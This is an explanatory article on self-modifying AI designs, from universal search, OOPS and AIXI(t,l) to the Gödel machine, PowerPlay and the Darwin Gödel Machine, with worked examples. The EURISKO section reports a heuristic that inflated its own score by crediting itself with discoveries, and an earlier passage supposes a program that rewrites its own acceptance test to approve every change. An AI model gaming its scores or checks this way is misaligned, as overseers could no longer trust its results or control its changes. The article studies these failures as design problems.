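# Self-modifying AI from the Gödel machine to PowerPlay and after: proof, search and testing

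## What a self-modifying program is and how its changes can be judged

A self-modifying program can change its own code or parameters, in some designs including the code that makes the changes. Artificial intelligence researchers have built and studied such programs since at least the early 1980s, hoping that a program able to rewrite how it learns would need less help from human programmers. The best-known design is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It rewrites itself only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. PowerPlay, from Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011), invents its own tasks and keeps a change once it has shown that the changed program solves a new task and retains its old skills. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Darwin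 Gödel Machine* (2025), is a coding agent, a language model equipped to carry out programming jobs. It edits its own source code and then takes a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), without proving that the edit is useful.

Any program with write access to its own files can change itself, even by overwriting a line at random, but it is hard to tell whether a change is good. A change may look harmless for weeks, or improve one task and worsen another. If it alters the part that learns, its effects appear only in how the program later develops. The designs differ mostly in how they judge changes.

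### Learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement

A small spam filter could modify itself using three pieces of code. The task routine gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the sum passes a threshold. The learning rule runs when the user corrects a mistake. It changes the weight of each word in that message by a fixed step, initially 0.1, up if the message was spam and down if it was not. The third piece of code edits the learning rule. Once a week, it halves the step if the filter made more mistakes than the week before.

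Without the third piece, this is ordinary learning. A fixed algorithm adjusts parameters, and the filter keeps learning in steps of 0.1 however long it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, puts two famous early programs in this class. They are Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network, and Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959. Both improved with feedback, but neither could change its own learning algorithm.

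Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) defined the difference using three terms in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*. The policy is all the parts of a learner that can change, and a learning algorithm is whatever changes the policy. If parts of the learning algorithm can also change, they belong to the policy, and the policy is self-modifying. In the filter with all three pieces, the policy includes both the step size and the word weights.

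A fourth piece of code could edit the third, a fifth could edit the fourth, and so on. The regress stops if the third piece can edit any line of the program, including its own. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner of this kind. It treats learning algorithms as actions that take time like any others but also change the policy, so it has no built-in boundary between learning, learning to learn and the levels above.

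Self-modification is a lasting change that a program makes to its own code or parameters, possibly including the part that makes such changes. The filter's running total changes with every word it reads, but this does not count because the total vanishes at the end of the message. Taken literally, the definition covers a program that adjusts its own weights by a fixed rule, though usage varies on this point. Ren and colleagues at one point reserve true self-improvement for systems that rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. However, their formal definition also includes agents whose weights an external optimiser updates, provided that the agent's own behaviour produced the training signal. For any particular design, it is useful to know whether the program can change its learning rule.

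A program that modifies itself does not necessarily improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished self-modification from self-improvement, and both from recursive self-improvement. His examples of mere self-modification include computer viruses that rewrite their code to evade detection software while keeping the same underlying algorithm. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which an improved system becomes better at finding further improvements. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system has kept alters how it produces the next improvement. A better set of word weights fails this test, while a better learning rule passes it, though maybe only for a while, because once the step has its best value, further tuning gains nothing. Yampolskiy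 illustrates such diminishing gains with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with no gain after a few more passes.

Recursion in this sense does not need a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The definition in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is about as broad, requiring only that an AI system help to improve whatever determines its later capabilities. Under definitions like these, a laboratory can improve recursively even if none of its programs edits its own code. A program can also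 edit itself for years without improving recursively, if the edits don't make it better at editing itself.

### Four questions to put to a design

An acceptance test is the rule for deciding whether a program keeps a proposed change. It may be a proof, a measured reward, a replay of old tasks or a benchmark score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this test a gate and stresses that it has to stop and give an answer, although whether the changed program is really better can depend on behaviour with no time limit. For example, a week's trial of a new spam filter does not test it on the mail of the next ten years. For a program with many jobs, the meaning of "better" may itself be unclear, since, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one domain can come with a loss in another.

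Four questions bring out most of what separates one self-modifying design from another:

- What may the program change?
- What proposes the changes?
- What accepts them?
- What stays fixed throughout?

Gong and colleagues divide the process in much the same way, into defining what can change, generating candidate updates, selecting among them and committing the chosen one.

Asking all four questions about the spam filter shows that it has no test for accepting changes. It may change its weights and its step size. The user's corrections and the weekly comparison prompt these changes, and the threshold and the third piece of code stay fixed. But the filter halves its step whenever mistakes rise and never checks whether that helped. One could add an acceptance test by having the filter save the old step and restore it if the mistakes keep rising. This is roughly the idea of the success-story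 algorithm, the 1990s method in the paper by Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering.

| Design | What may change | What proposes changes | What accepts them | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm, Schmidhuber and colleagues | The policy, which can include the learning strategy | Actions that the policy itself selects | Reward per unit of time since the change must beat the rate since the checkpoint before it; otherwise the algorithm undoes the change | The routine that compares the rates and undoes changes |
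| Gödel machine, Schmidhuber | All of the software, including the part that looks for proofs | The proof searcher, which pairs candidate rewrites with attempted proofs | A proof that switching now yields more utility than continuing unchanged | The hardware and the storage reserved for it, such as the clock |
| PowerPlay, Schmidhuber | The solver, the program or network whose skills are to grow | A search over pairs of a new task and a changed solver | A demonstration that the new solver handles the new task and all earlier ones, and that the old solver fails the new one | In the basic version, the outer loop and the acceptance rule |
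| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | The agent's own code, such as its tools and workflow | An earlier version of the agent, picked from a stored archive | The new version must compile and still be able to edit code; its benchmark score then affects its chance of becoming a parent | The language model, the upkeep of the archive and the rule for picking parents |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's acceptance test is lenient. A version that scores poorly stays in the archive, with some chance of producing descendants, as long as it can still edit code.

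Zhang and colleagues write that the Darwin Gödel Machine removes the need for a fixed, handcrafted agent that does the improving. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the design, classes the mechanism that generates the machine's improvement instructions as handcrafted and fixed. Both descriptions can be right, because the agent that carries out an edit changes from version to version, while the procedure that produces its instructions stays the same.

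Yampolskiy's survey leaves open whether any part of a self-modifying program has to stay fixed, and gives the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes as the obvious candidates. If a spam filter could freely modify the test its changes must pass, it could replace that test with one that approves every change, whether or not the change improves the filtering. The success-story algorithm, the basic PowerPlay and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid this by preventing the program from modifying the test. The Gödel machine can change even its measure of success, but only if it can prove that the new measure is better by the standard of the old one.

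### Axioms, proofs and their limits

A formal system has axioms, which are statements it takes as given, and inference rules, which derive new statements from earlier ones. The standard example is *modus ponens*, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last statement in a proof is a theorem. Checking a proof only requires comparing each line with the axioms and rules, so a program can do it.

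For a program to prove things about itself, its axioms must describe the machine it runs on, its code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, a 64-bit processor's instruction pointer, the register that holds its current position in the program, goes up by one at each step unless it overflows or the program jumps elsewhere. In another, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". The axioms for the spam filter would include the code of all three pieces, a rule that each correctly filed message counts for 1, and some assumption about future mail.

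A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because two statements that contradict each other cannot both be true. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement whatsoever, so a program that relied on one could find a proof in favour of any rewrite. Consistency alone doesn't make the proofs trustworthy, though. Suppose the filter's axioms say that half of all future mail will be spam, and the real share is 5%. There is no contradiction in that. The filter might correctly derive that it should lower its threshold, act on the proof and bury its owner's letters in the junk folder. (Moser and colleagues also use the word "sound", but of a gate that never accepts a change which fails to improve the program.)

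By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931), a consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Either such a statement or its negation is true, so there are truths that the system cannot prove. A program that accepts only proved improvements may therefore have to pass over real ones, as Schmidhuber points out.

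### Expected utility and O() notation

A proof that a rewrite is "useful" needs a number to be about. A utility function is the formal measure of success that a change is supposed to raise, and in an uncertain world the natural choice is an average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Schmidhuber's standard version is

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

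Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the current state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and the sum runs from the present to the end of the machine's life at $T$. The expected value $E_{\mu}$ is taken under $\mu$, a probability distribution over the ways the environment may react.

Suppose the spam filter earns 1 for every message it files correctly, has 100,000 messages ahead of it and gets 95% of them right, so its expected utility is 95,000. If it rewrote its learning rule, it would earn nothing on the next 200 messages while it reorganised itself. After that it would file 97% correctly with probability 0.7 and 93% with probability 0.3, an average of 95.8%. The expected utility of the rewrite is 99,800 × 0.958, or about 95,608, so the rewrite is worth making. With only 10,000 messages left, the same rewrite yields about 9,388 against 9,500 and is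 a mistake, because too few messages remain to make up for the 200 lost. Schmidhuber's formula needs no special rule for such cases because its sum already accounts for the time spent computing, including the search for proofs.

He also allows for other utility functions, such as one based on the worst case. On that measure the rewrite fails even with 100,000 messages to go, because 93% of 99,800 is 92,814. An acceptance test can only be as good as its utility function, and a proof does not help in choosing one.

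Computer scientists usually measure running time by how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the input. They write $f(n) = O(g(n))$ if there are positive constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $f(n) \le c\,g(n)$ for all $n > n_0$. The notation is designed to ignore constant factors, so a filter that needs $3n$ steps for a message of $n$ words and one that needs $10^{1000}\,n$ steps are both $O(n)$. A computer that had done $10^{18}$ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$ by now, so the second filter would not have finished even a one-word message. A third filter that needs $n^2$ steps is worse than the second in O() notation, but it is faster on every message of fewer than $10^{1000}$ words.

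Schmidhuber says that certain search methods with the best possible order of growth have constant slowdowns that are typically far more than $10^{1000}$. A program whose utility function counts actual steps has a reason to remove such a constant, but a theorem stated in O() notation cannot show whether it has done so.

### From measured reward to proof and back to measurement

In self-modifying AI, testing came before proof, although the names of the Gödel machine and its Darwinian successor can suggest the opposite order. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could already generate, modify and test its own problem-solving heuristics. As Ren and colleagues retell it, following a criticism that Schmidhuber made in 1987, its success depended heavily on a user who read the output and pruned the unproductive lines by hand, so a person did much of the acceptance testing.

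The success-story algorithm of the 1990s replaced that person with measured reward, and kept a change only as long as the learner went on collecting reward faster than before. Proof was introduced in 2003 to address two weaknesses of measurement. Measured reward shows how much past changes have helped so far, but relying on it may not lead to the best change available. A machine with a single life also cannot test every long-term plan, because properly testing even one would take its whole life. A proof about a plan's outcome, if the machine can find one, may take far less time than carrying out the plan.

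PowerPlay (2011) requires something narrower, a demonstration that the solver has gained one skill and kept the others. This can be a proof, but often the system can just run the solver and check the results, because each task comes with its own procedure for checking a solution and, in the standard case, a time limit.

By the 2020s, self-editing agents were usually judged by their benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. Their example is a testing tool added to a coding agent, which may help in the setup it was made for but confuse the agent in another. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that working systems across the recent literature have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees for local statistical checks. Learners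 that predate the proof-based approach also relied on measurement, keeping whatever worked.

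## Searching all programs: universal search, OOPS and Hutter's algorithms

A self-modifying system needs a way to find changes worth testing. The most general way is to try every possible program, but there are infinitely many programs and some never stop running. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published universal search, which handles both problems by dividing computing time among the programs. No other method can beat its running time by more than a constant factor. The Gödel machine later used universal search to look for proofs.

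In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov, whose work had inspired the method, found this kind of optimality too abstract and preferred another of Levin's results. Levin published both after he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could.

### How universal search shares out its time

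Universal search is for problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number may take a long time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. The search runs programs that might print an answer and checks what they print.

Every program $p$ starts with a prior probability $P(p)$. In the simplest case this is $2^{-l}$ for a program of $l$ bits, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The probabilities must not add up to more than 1, so the programming language has to ensure that no program is the beginning of a longer one. The search then works in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and in each phase it does the following:

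1. It takes every program with $P(p) \ge 2^{-i}$.
2. It runs each of them from the start for $2^i P(p)$ steps, which must also cover the checking of any output.
3. If no program has produced a solution, it moves on to phase $i+1$, where every program gets twice as long.

A program that never stops can't stall the search, because the search cuts it off. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total.

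Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It first runs in phase 10, for one step. Its allowance reaches 512 steps in phase 19 and 1,024 in phase 20, so it finishes in phase 20. By then the search has taken at most $2^{21} - 2$ steps, or about 2.1 million, which a computer running a million steps a second completes in about two seconds. If the shortest program that works has 40 bits and the same running time, the search continues until phase 50 and takes up to $2^{51}$ steps, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. On the same computer, that could take 71 years.

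The phase number is the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up. Levin uses this sum to measure how hard a solution $w$ is to find for a given problem $x$:

$$Kt(w \mid x) = \min_p \left[\, l(p) + \log T \,\right],$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $w$ from $x$, and $T$ is the time that $p$ takes to produce and check it. Universal search goes through solutions in order of $Kt$ and not of their own length. For a mathematician this is the more natural order, since a short proof can be much harder to find than a long one.

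If some program $p$ solves problems of size $n$ in $f(n)$ steps, universal search needs $O(f(n)/P(p))$ steps. Because $P(p)$ does not depend on $n$, this is $O(f(n))$. The bound holds for every such program, including the best algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. But the constant factor hidden by the O() notation is about 2,000 for the 10-bit program and about 2 trillion for the 40-bit one. The extra 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, multiply the search time by a billion. Most useful programs are far longer than 40 bits.

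Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some fairly universal and fairly efficient way of guessing. The constants depend on the language in which the search writes its programs, since each bit that the language wastes doubles the time. Levin leaves open a question about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match: for every algorithm that solves this problem, is there another that is ten times faster on infinitely many networks?

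His argument from human success is suggestive at best, and he calls his view of the brain just a feeling. He describes mathematics as the collective achievement of many people working through a huge number of papers. A mathematician who builds on those papers has a much shorter search than one who starts with nothing.

### Bias-optimality

The prior probabilities are the searcher's bias, its built-in view of which programs are likely to work. Schmidhuber defines what it means to use a given bias well. Let $P(q \mid r)$ be the prior probability of candidate $q$ for problem $r$, and let $t(q, r)$ be the time needed to create $q$ and test it on $r$. A searcher is $n$-bias-optimal, for some $n \ge 1$, if for every total search time $T$ it is certain to solve any problem $r$ in its class that has a solution $p$ with

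$$t(p, r) \le \frac{P(p \mid r)\, T}{n}.$$

It is bias-optimal if $n = 1$. A bias-optimal searcher would find the 10-bit program within 1,000 × 1,024 steps, or about a million. Universal search may take twice that, mainly because each phase repeats the work of the one before.

The definition takes the prior as given, so a bias-optimal searcher can still be slow if the prior suits the problem badly. For example, if the prior gives the only working program a probability of $2^{-40}$, the search may take $10^{15}$ steps.

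The same idea is practical when the list of candidates is short. A designer of planning software may not know whether to explore possible plans depth-first, following one plan to its end, or breadth-first, extending all plans together. Breadth-first search is often better, but it uses more memory, and moving data to disk can slow it down by a factor of 10,000 or more. Running both in parallel at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone.

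### OOPS: keeping old solutions

Universal search learns nothing from one problem to the next. If it took $10^{15}$ steps to find the 40-bit program, it would need as many to find it again. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which Schmidhuber published in successive versions from 2002 to 2004, proposed a search called OOPS that keeps the programs it finds. OOPS takes tasks one at a time in a given order and freezes each successful program, storing it where no later program can overwrite it. Later programs can still call the frozen code, or copy it elsewhere and edit the copy. If ten bits are enough to call a frozen 40-bit routine, the probability of using that routine rises from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-10}$.

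For task $n$, OOPS starts with a small time limit $T$ and proceeds as follows:

1. It spends up to half of $T$ on universal search among programs that begin with the most recently frozen program. It tests these only on task $n$.
2. It spends up to the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks from 1 to $n$.
3. If neither search succeeds, it doubles $T$ and tries again. Otherwise it freezes the successful program and goes on to the next task.

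In OOPS, a program that extends old code does not need retesting on the old tasks. The search adds an instruction only when a running program reaches the end of its code and needs another. The frozen code finishes the old tasks without needing more instructions, so the additions never run on those tasks.

The first instructions of a candidate program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, and so change how OOPS searches for the rest of that program. OOPS undoes the change once it has finished with the candidate.

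All this slows OOPS only a little compared with an ideal searcher that has the same prior and the same frozen code. Schmidhuber counts a factor of 2 for splitting the time between old and fresh code, another 2 for repeatedly doubling $T$, and another 2 for restoring the memory that each tested program has altered, which makes OOPS about 8-bias-optimal. He expected a factor below 100 once the overheads of real hardware were included.

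### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can generate it by moving the top $n - 1$ disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the other disks on top of it.

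Schmidhuber ran OOPS on an ordinary PC at one to two million steps a second. The programming language had 73 instructions, five of them specific to his tasks. Given only the Hanoi tasks, OOPS did not get beyond three disks within a week. He therefore put 30 easier tasks before the 30 Hanoi tasks, hoping the easier ones would teach it recursion. The easier task for each $n$ from 1 to 30 was to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, and to do the same for every smaller number.

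| Task solved | Total steps so far | Approximate time | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, $n = 1$ | 480,000 | Under a second | Code for this case only |
| Ones and twos, up to $n = 5$ | 3 billion | An hour | Repeated extensions of the same code, long and clumsy |
| Ones and twos, up to $n = 6$ | 31 billion | 0.3 days | A fresh program of five instructions that works for every $n$ |
| Hanoi, up to 2 disks | 260 billion | Over a day | Fresh code |
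| Hanoi, up to 3 disks | 541 billion | 3 days | A fresh program of ten instructions that works for any number of disks |
| Hanoi, up to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days | The same ten instructions |

Once OOPS had the general solver for ones and twos, it solved the remaining 24 tasks of that kind in about 20 milliseconds. After the third Hanoi task it had nothing more to discover, and it spent most of the later time executing the solution, which took 33 billion steps for 30 disks alone. Schmidhuber says conventional planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks. Those programs searched through sequences of moves, though, whereas OOPS searched for a program that generates the moves.

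The Hanoi solver's first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier solver's frozen code. It does not call that code, which would be no use for moving disks. Three of the boosted instructions, which define a procedure and let it call itself, then reappear in the part that solves the puzzle. Schmidhuber calculates a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the complete program. Without the earlier solver, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of only $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$. From such figures he estimates that the training sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, reducing it from several years to a few days. He did not run the search without training to completion to confirm this estimate.

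The experiment shows that OOPS can benefit from an earlier solution without being told how. It also shows how much Schmidhuber contributed. He picked the training tasks and raised the initial probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful, including the one that boosts other instructions. He notes that with hindsight he could have cut the language down to the instructions in the solver's main part. This would have helped more than the learning did, because the solver's probability would have been $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 13,000 times what OOPS achieved after its training. However, the language would no longer have been universal.

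OOPS also depends on someone to supply the sequence of tasks. Faced with a single hard task, it does not set itself easier ones first, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer than the final task would have taken alone. (PowerPlay, which can use OOPS for its search, invents its tasks itself.)

### HSEARCH: replacing the check with a proof

Many problems have no quick check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices). As far as he knew, checking a proposed product took about as long as computing one, so a search that checks countless wrong answers would be useless. His own algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, relies on proofs. It starts with a program that is known to solve the problem, perhaps very slowly, and looks for faster programs that provably do the same. Three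 processes run side by side:

- The proof search gets 10% of the time and works through all possible proofs. When it meets a proof that some program $p$ always gives the same output as the original program, and always finishes within a time bound $t_p$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
- The comparison of bounds, with another 10%, calculates the listed time bounds for the actual input $x$ and picks out the program with the lowest.
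- The remaining 80% goes on running the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each round can switch to a better program if one has turned up. The algorithm stops when a program finishes.

Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

Here $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound itself, which is often negligible for large inputs. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program but not on the input. In that paper, Hutter could reduce the factor of 5 only to just over 4. Schmidhuber reports, citing a personal communication from Hutter, that the factor can be reduced to $1 + \epsilon$ for any positive $\epsilon$.

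HSEARCH avoids universal search's huge multiplier but adds a huge constant. According to Hutter's analysis, the constant $c_p$ contains the factor $40 \cdot 2^{L+1}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the proof about $p$. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, this factor alone exceeds $10^{302}$. By the theorem, the constant stops mattering once the inputs are large enough, but no computer will ever receive an input of that size.

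Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous. He compares his algorithm with a method of matrix multiplication that is faster than the standard one in theory but slower at every practical size. He is still hopeful, because researchers had successfully applied versions of Levin's method despite its constants. But they did so on toy problems, with search spaces that the designers had restricted.

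Requiring proofs does have a theoretical benefit. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring any program that lacks a proof. But it may also prove more than its user needs. For example, someone who wants to factor one number doesn't need a proof that a program can factor all numbers.

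### Learning over a whole life: AIXI and AIXI(t,l)

Universal search tries a candidate, undoes its effects and tries the next. A reinforcement learner, a program that acts in an environment to collect as much reward as possible, often can't do this. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff can't undo the fall. Even if nothing goes wrong, fully testing one long-term plan would take the learner's whole lifetime, leaving no time to try another.

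Testing policies on a short stretch of the agent's life can favor the wrong one. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial $n$ the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box $2^n$. For the first nine trials the left box is the better choice, most recently with 900 francs against 512, so a search for the policy that would have done best so far settles on the left box. In trial 10 the right box holds 1,024 francs against 1,000, and by trial 20 it holds over a million against 2,000. To switch in time, the agent has to predict rewards it has not yet seen.

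AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that predicts as well as possible. It considers a large class of environments, for example all those that a computer could simulate. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$ and combines their predictions into a mixture, $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$. The agent's observations shift the weight towards the environments that predicted them. At each step AIXI chooses the action that begins the sequence with the highest reward expected under $\xi$, up to some horizon. Its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, in any class of environments where some agent can achieve this. But no computer can run AIXI, because the full mixture is not computable.

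AIXI(t,l) is the version of AIXI for limited computing resources. Ideally, an agent that computes for $t$ steps per action would do at least as well as any other program with the same limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that such an agent may not exist, and describes one that takes $2^l$ times as long. It runs every program of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps and follows the best.

To make this possible, each program must output an action and an estimate of its expected future reward. A program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXI(t,l) begins with a set-up phase. It searches all proofs of up to $L$ bits and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. Before each action, it runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

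Schmidhuber puts the set-up time at $O(L \cdot 2^L)$ and the time per action at $O(t \cdot 2^l)$. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives $O(L^2 \cdot 2^L)$ for the set-up. Even if the hidden constants are 1, these times are impractically long. With programs of up to $l = 40$ bits and $t = 1{,}000$ steps each, a computer that does a million steps a second would need about 35 years for every action. With proofs of up to $L = 100$ bits, about a dozen characters, the set-up would take it more than $10^{18}$ years by Schmidhuber's formula.

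*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents that have no separate time limit for each candidate environment and stop computing only at the deadline for each action. They can handle a wider range of environments as a result, but they have to simulate the environment many times before every action.

### Why the constants never shrink

A faster search method is itself a program, so universal search will eventually try it as a candidate. Hutter applies this reasoning to a cruder scheme, which gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on down the list. Universal search is on that list, so the crude scheme is at most a constant factor slower than universal search, though the factor is large. Such constants remain because universal search never increases a program's share of the time, however well the program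 performs. A very good search program of 1,000 bits gets $2^{-1000}$ of the time on one problem and the same share on the next.

Neither HSEARCH nor AIXI(t,l) can improve its own proof search. Even if HSEARCH found a proof that this search could run twice as fast, it could not use the proof, because it searches only for statements about programs that solve the user's problem and cannot replace its own parts.

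OOPS is a partial exception. Its frozen programs are a lasting change that can speed up later searches, and a candidate's opening instructions can change how OOPS searches for the rest of that candidate. However, no program that OOPS finds can change the equal split of time, the doubling time limit or the rule for freezing code.

A learner with a limited life can lose reward by following a fixed procedure, even one that is optimal in O() notation. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to press a lever again and again. AIXI(t,l) would complete its entire set-up before first pressing the lever, and would forgo the reward until then. A short proof could show that breaking off the set-up to start pressing would earn more reward, but AIXI(t,l) could not act on it.

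## Keeping changes by measured reward: self-modifying learners before 2003

Some programs older and simpler than HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) could change how they learned without having to prove first that the change would help. Lenat's EURISKO relied on its own scores and his judgement. The learners Schmidhuber designed between 1987 and 1997 relied on evolution, gradient descent and finally a running record of reward.

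### EURISKO

A heuristic is a rule of thumb, for example that an operation which has often been useful is worth generalising. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that stored its heuristics in the same format as the mathematical concepts, spaceships and circuits it worked on, so it could apply heuristics to other heuristics. Each heuristic had a score from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. EURISKO once loosened a heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with "or". The new version passed its preliminary check more often but was relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against such replacements.

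EURISKO's fleets won national tournaments of a spaceship war game in 1981 and 1982. The program tested design rules in simulated battles and favoured those behind the winning fleets. But Lenat also reviewed the night's heuristics each morning, removing those he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

One new heuristic soon reached a score of 999. Lenat eventually worked out that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of the code and could have altered any safeguard, so Lenat made a small part of the program impossible for them to change. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled the order of its work, but Lenat reports that these edits always caused bugs.

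### Meta-evolution and the self-referential weight matrix

Genetic programming creates new programs by varying existing ones and keeps those that perform best. Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), applied this method to itself, so that the programs under selection were methods for evolving programs. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, recalls that the design had further levels above that. Selection kept a method if the programs it evolved did well.

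The thesis also described a simple language that could extend itself, and its experiments were on this language. According to the abstract, the results do not show concrete cases of self-reference, and the available computers were too weak to make such cases likely. Schmidhuber (2017) nevertheless lists the thesis as the first concrete example of recursive self-improvement. That description may fit the design, but the experiments don't support it.

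His self-referential weight matrix of 1993 was a recurrent neural network, a network with loops that let earlier inputs influence later outputs. Normally an outside algorithm changes the weights, which are the strengths of a network's connections. This network had special outputs that let it select any of its own connections, read the weight and change it. The number of these outputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections, since about 20 binary digits can identify any one of a million connections. The network also received its own errors or rewards as inputs, so in principle it could run any learning algorithm on itself.

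Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error, set the network's starting weights. It moved them towards values from which the network went on to change itself usefully. No test accepted or rejected the individual changes that the network made during a training episode, and gradient descent itself stayed fixed.

### How the success-story algorithm keeps and undoes changes

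A learner with a single life can't go back to its starting weights and try again. For such learners, Schmidhuber proposed incremental self-improvement, a way of building a policy that changes itself, in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994). The success-story algorithm determines which changes last.

The policy is a row of program cells, each with a probability for every possible instruction. The learner goes through the cells, draws instructions at random according to these probabilities and executes them. Most instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment, but two concern the policy itself:

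- One raises the probability of a chosen entry in a chosen cell, by 15% in the 1997 experiments, and rescales the others. The entry can be this same instruction, so the learner can make itself more likely to change itself.
- The other ends a series of changes, blocks new ones for a while and sets how many rewards must arrive before the next checkpoint.

All the probabilities start out equal, so the first changes are random. None can fall below a small minimum, which keeps every instruction available.

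Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on top of a stack, a pile from which it can only remove the top item. At a checkpoint at time $t$, when the total reward so far is $R(t)$, the success-story algorithm does the following:

1. If the stack contains no earlier checkpoint, it records $t$ and $R(t)$ there, and the learner carries on.
2. Otherwise it calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest recorded checkpoint. It compares this with the rate since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of life if there is none.
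3. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is higher, it records the new checkpoint, and the learner carries on.
4. If not, it restores the probabilities saved since the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint from the stack and returns to step 1.

All changes between two checkpoints therefore stand or fall together. If the surviving checkpoints are $t_1 < t_2 < \ldots < t_V$, then at the end of the procedure

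$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \ldots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

Suppose a learner has collected a total reward of 50 by time 100. It changed its policy at time 40, when the total was 10, and again at time 80, when the total was 42, with a checkpoint just before each change. Its reward rate is 50/100 = 0.5 since the start, 40/60 ≈ 0.67 since time 40 and 8/20 = 0.4 since time 80. The algorithm undoes the change made at time 80 because 0.4 is less than 0.67, and it keeps the change made at time 40 because 0.67 is more than 0.5.

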